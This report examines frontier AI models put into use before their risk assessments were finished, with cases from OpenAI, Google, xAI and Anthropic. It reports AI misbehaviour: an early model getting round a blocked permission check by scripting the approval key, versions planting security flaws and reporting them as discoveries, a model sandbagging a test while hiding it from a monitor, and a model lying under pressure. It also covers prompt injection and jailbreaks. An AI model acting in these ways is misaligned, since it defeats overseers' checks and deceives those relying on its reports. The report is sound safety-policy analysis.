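# Running a frontier AI model before its risk assessment is finished

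## What can still be unfinished when a model goes into use

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train such models and sell access to them. The developer carries out a risk assessment for each model, consisting of the tests, analysis and written judgement it uses to decide whether the model's risks are acceptable. The assessment mostly covers severe risks: help with making a biological weapon, attacks on computer systems, or a model acting against its instructions while it has wide access to a company's machines.

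Use and assessment overlap. A developer's own staff may work with a new model for weeks before customers get access, and some tests, reports or outside checks may still be unfinished when they do. How much that matters depends on what is missing and whether the developer can still withdraw the model.

### From training to general release

The parts of an assessment come due at different times.

| Part | Question | Usual timing |
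|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Could the model help someone cause severe harm? | From late training on, with a last round on the version meant for release |
| Behaviour (or alignment) tests | What does the model do unprompted, for instance when a restriction blocks its task? | During training, before internal use and throughout it |
| Safeguard tests | Do refusals, filters and monitors hold against people who try to get round them? | Before outsiders get access, and again afterwards |
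| Written risk judgement | Given the results and the safeguards, is the remaining risk acceptable? | Before release |
| Outside review | Do people independent of the developer reach the same view? | In the last weeks before release, often running past it |
| Publication | What can everyone else read? | On release day or later |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went through most of these steps in early 2026. Training produces a series of saved versions, called snapshots, and Anthropic tested several of them. One had no safeguards, because a model's refusals can hide what it can do. Anthropic had let staff use earlier models as soon as a snapshot passed the checks made during training. According to its system card, Mythos Preview looked so much stronger than its predecessors that Anthropic kept it out of its internal coding tools for a further 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick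 checks in parallel. These included replaying a week of real internal coding requests and trying to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model. The team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, and internal use began on 24 February.

Anthropic later wrote that the 24-hour check had missed the most concerning behaviour it saw in this model, which emerged only in monitored internal use. Its automated tester could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, the worst behaviour was rare, and a small test group gave the model far fewer kinds of work than a whole company does. In one of the episodes that monitoring found, an early version of the model was blocked from starting a second agent with permission checks switched off. It then started one with the checks on and wrote a script that pressed the approval key for it.

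In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners for defensive security work, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. On 9 June it released a later model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, after building filters that it considered strong enough. Its launch announcement reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards across a wide range of requests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had meanwhile made progress towards one in a brief first testing window, and its review was still unfinished on the day of the public release.

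Developers usually release a model with a system card, also called a model card, which reports their safety test results for that model. Anthropic also writes periodic Risk Reports on all its covered models together. Developers can revise a system card after release. OpenAI revised the one for its GPT-6 Astra on three dates in September 2026, once to correct health-test results that a misconfiguration had distorted.

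### Thresholds and who applies them

Test scores alone do not settle whether a risk is acceptable, so most large developers have written safety frameworks built around capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the logic as an if-then rule. If a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of control must reach a matching level, and a developer that cannot achieve this should pause.

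Each company sets its own thresholds, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how they differ. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity is "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

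People inside the company apply the rule. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides. These processes leave much room for discretion. Stelling and colleagues examined twelve companies' frameworks and scored every one below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, because the thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" that weren't tied to anything measurable.

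### Four kinds of unfinished assessment

The complaint that a company released a model "before the risk assessment was finished" can mean four different things, which call for different remedies. An invented developer and its coding model serve as the example for all four.

Sometimes the tests are unfinished, a problem that more time would solve. The invented developer gives its model to 400 engineers on a Monday, three weeks before the start of a laboratory study in which volunteers attempt biology procedures with and without the model's help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a real case. When the model went on general release on 3 September 2026, UK AISI had not been able to complete its tests of whether the model could evade monitoring while working as an agent.

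Tests can also finish without settling the question. In the invented laboratory study, the volunteers who had the model did somewhat better, but there were so few of them that chance could explain the difference. Waiting longer with the same data would not help. The developer needs a better test, or it can treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI was in this position on 7 August, when it announced that preliminary results for Astra meant it could not rule out the Critical level. It continued testing and paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, OpenAI had determined that the model met the threshold, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports.

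Some questions take longer than four weeks to settle. Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale on many of Anthropic's most concrete tests, so the company had to rely partly on noisy trends and its own staff's impressions. A model may also be able to distort its own test results. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately failed, compared with nearly 100% for the previous model. OpenAI had to ask for this behaviour, so the result shows what Astra can do and is not evidence that it faked its ordinary scores.

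A developer may also have reached its judgement but not published it. Suppose the invented company's safety committee signs its report on 1 March, customers get the model on 2 March, and the report appears in the middle of April. Until then, everyone outside the company has to take the conclusion on trust. This happens routinely with internal use. Anthropic's staff, for example, were using Mythos Preview from February, but its system card came out in April. Some material is never published. OpenAI releases only a summary of its internal Safeguards Report because it says the full text could help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold details from the public, but a weaker one for withholding them from a trusted reviewer.

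In the remaining case, the developer has published its judgement but no outsider has checked it. The hypothetical developer publishes on release day next time, but bases its conclusion on an in-house test whose questions, transcripts and scoring nobody else has seen. Outside testing reduces this problem but may not remove it, because a tester may answer a narrower question than the one the developer decided. For example, UK AISI found that Astra had abilities that could enable it to evade monitoring, but expressly made no claim about how well monitoring works on the model overall.

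### What only use can show, and what could have come sooner

Some evidence, most plainly evidence of rare behaviour, does not exist until people use the model. Monitoring of Mythos Preview's internal use found clearly dishonest acts by earlier versions in less than 0.0002% of completions, or fewer than one in 500,000. For instance, when asked to look for security flaws, those versions occasionally planted a flaw in a sandboxed copy of the software, then reported it as a discovery. A test of 10,000 conversations would almost certainly have missed behaviour this rare.

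Testers can also miss jailbreaks that come to light only after release. Government, private and in-house testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. Three days after launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, apparently because it had learned of a way around those safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputes that the finding was serious. It says the technique was narrow and exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic received the report of the technique after release.

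People also get better at drawing abilities out of an unchanged model. OpenAI calls its test results for Astra a lower bound, since further training, longer runs or better supporting software could bring out more. Even a completed judgement can therefore change. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour at "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

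Some of these gaps can be closed before release, though. Anthropic's review of its 24-hour check recommended trial runs on an earlier snapshot, which would have taken some planning but added no exposure. The same is true of a longer testing window for UK AISI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to gather, before release, some of the evidence that normally comes from real use. The developer takes past conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, keeps the opening of each, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Reviewers can then look for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how common they will be. OpenAI ran a similar simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Because the openings come from people using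 an older model, the method reveals little about what users will try only once a stronger one exists.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* similarly divides the work into light tests at set points in a model's life, a full assessment before the model goes on the market, and monitoring afterwards.

### Waiting, going ahead, and taking a model back

While a developer holds a model back, security teams go without a tool that could find flaws before attackers do, and researchers go without help. A developer that waits alone may also lose customers to a rival whose model is no better tested. Putting the model into use before the assessment is finished exposes people to a risk nobody has yet measured, including many who will never use the model or benefit from it. Developers often look for a compromise. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon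 as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", so it sent most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model, and much of the burden fell on legitimate biologists.

Whether such a bargain is reasonable depends largely on whether the developer can reverse it. Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic or its business partners controlled. The government's order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* that access ended late that day. Customers got the model back on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Switching a model off prevents further use, but it doesn't undo an attack already carried out or recover stolen weights.

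Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't shut the model down. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore asks developers to estimate, before development starts, the "safety gap", which is the difference in dangerous ability between the model with its safeguards and the same model without them. The gap widens as models get larger. If a bad result comes in a month after the release, the developer can warn people but can't recall the model.

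The assessment lag is the time from a model's first use to the completion of its risk assessment. First use includes internal use, so a model released with a full system card may still have run inside the company for weeks before its assessment was finished. The release interval is the time between one of a developer's frontier models and the next. If the lag is longer than the interval, the developer is still assessing one frontier model when it starts using the next. It can be hard to say which releases count. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, followed by Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. But Anthropic considered neither of the later models an advance on its most capable one, and for Opus 5 it relied in part on its earlier assessment of Fable 5.

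## Models released before their safety reports or without outside tests

In 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each released a leading model or a product built on one and published the safety report weeks later. No law set a deadline for such reports at the time, but all three companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under this voluntary text, a developer assesses a model's risks before deploying it and reports publicly on the result, though the text gave no deadline for the report. Signatories also agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in the assessment. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* quotes this clause in its case against Google.

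| System | Release | First safety report | First detailed results on dangerous capabilities | Company's reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February (23 days) | 25 February (23 days) | The report would come when more customers got access |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April (22 days) | 28 April (34 days) | The release was "experimental" |
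| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Dated 20 August (42 days) | Dated 20 August (42 days) | None given |

### OpenAI's deep research

Deep research is a ChatGPT agent that spends up to half an hour searching the web and then writes a report with citations. At launch it ran on an early version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI opened it on 2 February to subscribers on the Pro plan, which cost $200 a month. In a note added the next day to its launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI said it had carried out safety testing and governance reviews, had rated the system Medium risk, and would publish a system card when it widened access to the Plus plan, which cost $20 a month. It published the card on 25 February, and Plus subscribers began getting the tool the same day (Willison, 2025).

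The "Medium" rating had told outsiders little, because OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release only models rated Medium or lower. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reported that the system was at Medium in all four categories that OpenAI tracked, and that it was the first OpenAI model to reach that level in cybersecurity. In biology, several tests indicated that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A model that could do this would have been rated High, and the company's rules would have barred its release.

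The card also covered a risk specific to agents that read web pages, which is that they may follow instructions hidden in a page. Before OpenAI's fixes, text attacks of this kind succeeded 1.5% to 4% of the time, and image attacks up to 18.5% of the time. After the fixes nearly all of them failed, although one image attack still worked once in 38 attempts.

This was the most orderly of the three releases. OpenAI announced in advance what would trigger the report, and limited access to a small paying group until then. But its testing was not quite finished on 2 February. In the launch post, OpenAI made the wider release conditional on further safety checks. According to the card, it used the interval for more human probing and automated testing of selected risks, while Pro subscribers were using the system.

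### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) introduced "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental" on 25 March as Google's most intelligent model. Developers and paying subscribers could use it that day. Google said it wanted the model in more people's hands "asap", and within about a week it had extended access to free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions according to TIME.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published the card on 16 April, and most of it dealt with performance. The safety results in the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) were mainly five automated scores, each given as a change from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google said it had tested for dangerous capabilities under its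 Frontier Safety Framework, but it gave none of the results and did not mention outside testers. An AI governance expert quoted by Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, called the document "meager" and "worrisome".

On 28 April Google replaced the earlier model card with a 17-page version that did contain dangerous-capability results, and it updated the card again on 9 May. In the May version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google reported that the model had reached none of the company's critical capability levels, the points at which Google expects a model without extra safeguards to pose a significant risk of severe harm. But the model had reached an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google sets these thresholds well below the critical levels to give early warning, and it was responding by testing more often and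 speeding up work on safeguards.

The same passage explains how Google decides when a model needs testing. If one model stays under an alert threshold, Google assumes that models built before the next scheduled round of tests will stay under the critical level. Its tests of Gemini 2.0 therefore gave it confidence about Gemini 2.5 in advance. Gemini 2.5 did stay under the critical levels, as Google had forecast. In the April card, Google wrote that it had held its evaluations "prior to release". The matching sentence in the May version omits those words, which may be ordinary editing. Neither document shows how much of the dangerous-capability testing on Gemini 2.5 itself was complete when Google released it on 25 March.

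### The "experimental" label and the complaint from Parliament

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, gave Google's fullest explanation on 3 April. Doshi told the news site TechCrunch that the company had already run safety tests but had not published a card because the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google used such releases to put a model out in a limited way, gather feedback and improve it before the production launch, when it would publish the card.

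The model's experimental status is a poor explanation for its lack of a model card, because Google had just offered it to every free user. The explanation might be fair for a trial with a few thousand volunteers. Google's own documents weaken it further. The performance scores in the April card came from the experimental version of 25 March, and in May Google added a footnote clarifying that the model called "Preview" in the April card was the one now called "Experimental". So the first card Google published was for that same experimental model.

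A provisional label also doesn't have to delay a report. OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" in a system card dated 27 February, the day the model was released. Such a label helps businesses decide whether to build on a model, since the developer may change or withdraw it, but it doesn't affect the information someone could get from the model to make a weapon.

Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments in an open letter released on 29 August by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked the company to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name the government agencies and other outside testers involved in each release, with the dates of their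 tests. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It did not repeat the "experimental" argument.

Google told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March. Google also named three private testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

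The parliamentarians' charge of late publication is weaker than it sounds, because the Seoul text sets no deadline and Google had published substantial results within five weeks. Their complaint about outside testers is much stronger. The first model card did not mention them, the second mentioned them without names, and Google identified them five months after release, after reporters had asked about government involvement and got no direct answer.

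### xAI's Grok 4

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) announced the model on 9 July and made it available the same day to subscribers and, through a programming interface, to businesses. No safety report came with it. When Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether one existed or would appear, the company did not respond. The nearest thing to an answer came from Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, who wrote on X that it was false to suggest the company had run no dangerous-capability tests. Hendrycks gave no results.

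xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the words "Last updated: August 20, 2025", 42 days after the release. The actual date of publication is less certain. TIME was still reporting on 29 August that xAI had yet to release a report, so the card may have gone online later than its date, or it may have appeared with so little notice that reporters missed it.

What it contained was not trivial. xAI's area of highest concern was biology, where the model did far better than human experts on two tests of laboratory troubleshooting:

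| Test | Human experts | Grok 4, business version | Grok 4, consumer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in biological protocols (BioLP-Bench) | 38.4% | 47% | 44% |
| Solving practical virology problems (VCT) | 22.1% | 60% | 71% |

These are written tests, and xAI noted that a high score means a greater capability to assist weapons development, not necessarily a greater risk. The company had responded with filters that block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons, and it rated the overall risk as low. On a test of whether a model lies under pressure, Grok 4 knowingly made false statements in 43% of cases, even when instructed to be honest.

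The card describes the versions "now available to our customers" and the safeguards in place "as of this writing", in August. By then, xAI had changed the model's instructions after users found, following the launch, that it searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own and that, when asked for its surname, it answered "MechaHitler", a name it had picked up from a viral joke. It is unclear from the card whether the weapons filters were running on 9 July, which is the most important open question about a model that beat experts by this margin.

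### Reporting and outside testing in 2026

xAI has since published cards more regularly. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) both describe safety testing before release, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers misuse, loss of control and dangerous capabilities. A card alone does not impress outside graders much. In the July 2026 safety index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh with a failing grade. The best mark, Anthropic's, was a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's wider finding that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful.

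It is often hard to tell later whether a model card was ready on release day, because companies overwrite the old version. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's own list, shows Gemini 2.5 Pro as "Updated 27 June 2025", and the entry doesn't show the gap in March and April. xAI did better with its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), which gives its original date, 12 August, and lists the changes made five days later. California and the EU now set legal deadlines for some of these documents, which should make the dates matter more.

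In China, most releases come with no published safety results at all. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, among them Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot. For each model it looked for a published safety result that it could match to that specific model. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the outcome, citing Reuters:

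| Finding | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| of which available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure that SemiAnalysis couldn't tie to one model.

These figures count only published results, and the companies may have tested privately, as SemiAnalysis acknowledged. The count also includes every kind of release over almost six years, an average of 95 per company, and few of those can have been frontier models when they appeared. For both reasons, the 3.6% figure does not show what share of their frontier models Chinese developers test. The timing of the results is more telling, since only nine of the 31 models with a published result had it by launch. Several of these companies publish their models' weights, which lets outside researchers test the models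 without permission, but only after it is too late to recall them.

Outside review before release has become less dependable elsewhere too. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 9 September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI. The decision raised fears in Britain that the US government would end up as the only reviewer of frontier models. Concern was also growing about how little the Trump administration had disclosed of its AI security framework.

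Such a refusal can be consistent with the Seoul text, under which developers are to consider external evaluations only "as appropriate". A model that one institute hasn't examined may also have had other outside testers. But UK AISI made quick progress against Fable 5's safeguards in June, which suggests that its absence from testing is a real loss.

### Whether a late report does harm if the tests were on time

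If a developer has tested a model and fixed the problems it found, the first customers face the same risk whether the safety report comes out with the model or three weeks later. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic who severely criticized the Grok 4 release, made a similar distinction. In a post quoted by Futurism, Marks wrote that Google and OpenAI had their own problems, but "they at least do something" to assess safety before deployment and document it. Rushing a report to meet a release date will probably also lead to more errors like those in the Grok 4.6 card, whose corrections included its results on self-harm and honesty.

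This defence assumes that the tests were on time, which nobody outside the company can check between a model's release and its safety report. Outsiders had only an adviser's word for Grok 4 and a spokesperson's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also cannot judge during that period whether the tests were any good or whether the results called for stronger safeguards, which were Marks's other questions about Grok 4.

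Other people also need the findings for their own decisions. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned their models were close to helping people build biological weapons. Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposed to be better than those models, but outsiders had no way to tell whether it raised the same risk. The cyber alert is an even clearer example. If the model reached the threshold before 25 March, Google released it while keeping an early warning from the people who defend computer networks. If it reached the threshold later, hundreds of millions of people had access before an important test was complete, and the premise is false.

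Customers also have to decide whether to use a model before its safety report is out. When Grok 4 came out, shortly after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler, Willison (2025) listed the missing model card among reasons for developers to distrust it. A company that builds a product on a new model in its first week may find it expensive to switch by the sixth, whatever the report contains. Users of deep research let an agent read untrusted web pages for 23 days before they could see how often a malicious page might take it over.

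Late reports can also make it harder to reconstruct what the developer knew at release. Between April and May, Google changed its automated safety tests and recalculated the scores for the same experimental model. The model's measured improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro shrank from 4.2 percentage points to 0.8 on image prompts and grew from 3.6 to 7.0 on text prompts. Google disclosed the change and had reason to prefer the newer tests. But the people who approved the release in March may have relied on the older scores, which the May card omits.

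Most of this loss is avoidable even when the full report isn't ready. OpenAI's note of 3 February was a single paragraph. If OpenAI had added one sentence giving the four separate ratings and the warning about biology, outsiders would have learned the most important thing in the card three weeks earlier.

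## Claude Opus 4: stricter safeguards before the tests had settled the question

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a system card with the model, which Google had not done for Gemini 2.5 Pro two months earlier. But Anthropic's tests had not settled one of the main questions in the card, whether the model could significantly help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action" and continued testing.

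At the time, Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its earlier models had run under ASL-2, the baseline. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) compares what an attacker with money, a year to work and no specialist knowledge could do with the model to what the same attacker could do with what was online in 2023.

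The policy required Anthropic to show that a model was safe enough for ASL-2. To do this, Anthropic had to identify the likely routes to harm, test whether the model lacked the necessary skills, try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw those skills out, and forecast how the results might change before the next round of tests. If it could not make that case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. In a footnote, Anthropic said it expected "a substantial period" in which it could neither show that a model was close to the threshold nor rule it out.

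Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was below the threshold but had improved on biology tasks. After launching it, Anthropic decided to build the ASL-3 safeguards for its next top model whether or not they proved necessary, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

### Test results that pointed both ways

In the most realistic test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic also gave the models long virology tasks to complete on their own, and compared the models' answers to weapons-related questions with experts' answers. It ran the same tests on Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Opus 4.

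| Test | Anthropic's limits | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: average score compared with the internet-only group | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First virology task | Below 50% clears the model; above 80% counts against it | 83% | 55% |
| Second virology task | Same limits | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions answered better than experts | Concern from 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

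Strictly speaking, Opus 4 passed the planning trial, but Anthropic reasonably judged the result too close to the limit to rely on. The internet-only group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%. If the internet-only group had averaged 22%, the ratio would have exceeded the limit of 2.8, and a three-point difference could easily arise by chance among so few people. However, every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

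The trial also could not have shown that a model was dangerous, though it could help to clear one. The comparison group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high, short of the fivefold mark.

The remaining evidence was also mixed. Opus 4 exceeded the upper limit on one virology task and fell between the limits on the other. It did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Opus 4 beat experts on the virology test that xAI later used for Grok 4, but Sonnet 3.7 had already done the same, so the test no longer separated safer models from more dangerous ones. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned Opus 4 over three days and found that it posed substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

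Anthropic applied its burden of proof less strictly to Sonnet 4. Both of the model's virology scores fell between the lower and upper limits, where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. The company noted that the scores were below the upper limit, which is a weaker finding than being below the lower one. In the planning trial, it had used an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet 4. Anthropic planned further testing but released the model under ASL-2, confident that the results would not change its decision. Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 was about as risky as Sonnet 3.7 supported that judgement. Still, Anthropic released Sonnet 4, like Opus 4, before finishing its tests, and did so without extra safeguards to cover the uncertainty.

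### What ASL-3 required and what it left out

Under the ASL-3 rules on misuse, Anthropic had to show that its defences would hold against persistent attempts to extract dangerous help. Its main addition was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block harmful exchanges. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless conversations. They mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, because the experts Anthropic consulted thought most of the danger came from long, repeated assistance. They were not meant to block single facts such as sarin's chemical formula.

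In addition to the classifiers, Anthropic ran slower monitoring of past conversations and paid outsiders to report jailbreaks. It planned to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a jailbreak. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions.

The rules on theft covered the model's weights, and Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls. For example, staff needed a second person's approval to access the weights, and limits on outgoing data would slow down a thief copying such large files. But ASL-3 did not cover governments that specifically targeted Anthropic, or insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic had widened the exclusion for insiders on 14 May, the same month as the release. Anthropic argued that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give many people access to an unguarded model.

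A larger gap was that the threshold concerned four kinds of weapon, but the classifiers at first dealt only with biological ones. A user asking for help with a chemical weapon therefore mainly faced the older defences. Anthropic also ran no chemical tests of its own, relying on analysis by UK AISI and its American counterpart, and it left nuclear and radiological testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

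The new safeguards blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic repeated its biology prompts, which were single, direct requests. But attackers in the bug bounty and other exercises found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company said it knew how to fix.

Anthropic also said in its launch announcement that it might "remove or adjust" the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. It did not say when it would reach a conclusion, or what would happen if it never did.

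### The interim clause

The ASL-3 safeguards were ready for Opus 4, but version 2.2 of the policy also covered the case in which they were not. If a model needed ASL-3 and Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place at once, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Anthropic listed several ways of doing so:

- For a model in use, it could block certain answers, hand a subject over to a less capable model, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive.
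- For the weights, it could move them to an isolated network used for nothing else.
- If no such measure was adequate, it would withdraw the model and substitute one below the threshold, or delete the weights.
- It would not train an equally or more capable model until ASL-3 security was in place.

The temporary measures had to be quicker or simpler than the full standard while giving the same level of assurance. This was a demanding test, and the withdrawal rule applied if the measures failed it, but Anthropic did not say how many days "promptly" allowed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether a temporary measure was good enough. They had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy, but did not need approval from either.

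Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around periodic Risk Reports and dropped the clause, which had required a company without its safeguards in place to find an equivalent or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, commits the company to keeping its safeguards as described or reporting noteworthy departures, generally in a later Risk Report. The company should also make "a strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing risk, but this expressly excludes temporary changes. If its safeguards lapse, it now mainly has to explain the lapse afterwards.

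One of the old measures survived in practice, since Fable 5 launched with a weaker model handling most of its biology and chemistry questions.

### OpenAI's rating for ChatGPT agent, and the ratings of 2026

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which could research a question, operate a web browser and run programs. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), dated 17 July, rated the agent High for biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that the company had never used the rating before.

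The agent's test scores, like Astra's a year later, might have understated what the model could do. They might also have overstated its own reasoning ability, because the agent could look up answers on the web.

The rating came with extra safeguards, including refusals of requests that might serve a weapons project and systems that flagged suspicious requests for expert review. One OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without them. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended that other developers adopt precautionary ratings too. A more critical review, *ChatGPT Agent*, noted that OpenAI had not said whether it had put in place the security controls that go with a High rating. This is a serious omission, because outsiders can judge a precautionary rating only by the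 protections it triggers. Anthropic had at least published a long list of its controls.

OpenAI repeated the precautionary wording almost unchanged in its system card for gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model in the GPT-5 family. By September 2026 it had replaced precaution with a firm finding, at least in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level in that area. OpenAI took less than four weeks to settle whether the model had reached that level.

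The difference in speed probably comes from what is being tested. A model that finds and exploits an unknown flaw in real software has demonstrated the ability. Developers can't responsibly ask a novice to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they have to infer the danger from written plans and harmless laboratory work.

Anthropic, by contrast, has largely stopped trying to determine whether each new model crosses a capability threshold. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic uses ASLs to describe its existing safeguards and no longer uses them to set lists of controls for future capabilities. For models that could help make known chemical or biological weapons, it promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections. The safeguards it adopted provisionally in May 2025 are now a minimum, with no condition for removing them.

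### What the method depends on

Precautionary classification reduces the harm a late answer can cause. If further study had shown that Opus 4 was above the threshold, the classifiers would already have been running. Had Anthropic waited for proof before adding them, the public would have used the model for months under weaker safeguards. If Opus 4 had turned out to be below the threshold, the classifiers would have used some extra computing and caused some refusals of legitimate biology questions.

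Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asked whether Anthropic's evaluations supported the move to ASL-3. Under the policy, the evaluations only had to leave open whether Opus 4 was safe enough for ASL-2, and they clearly did. They didn't have to show that the model was dangerous.

But the burden of proof shifts only for dangers that have a threshold in the policy. Version 2.2 set thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research, but not for cyberattacks, which it marked for further investigation. Anthropic could test cyber abilities before or after release, and doubt about the results would not have triggered ASL-3. Less than a year later, Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release because of its cyber abilities.

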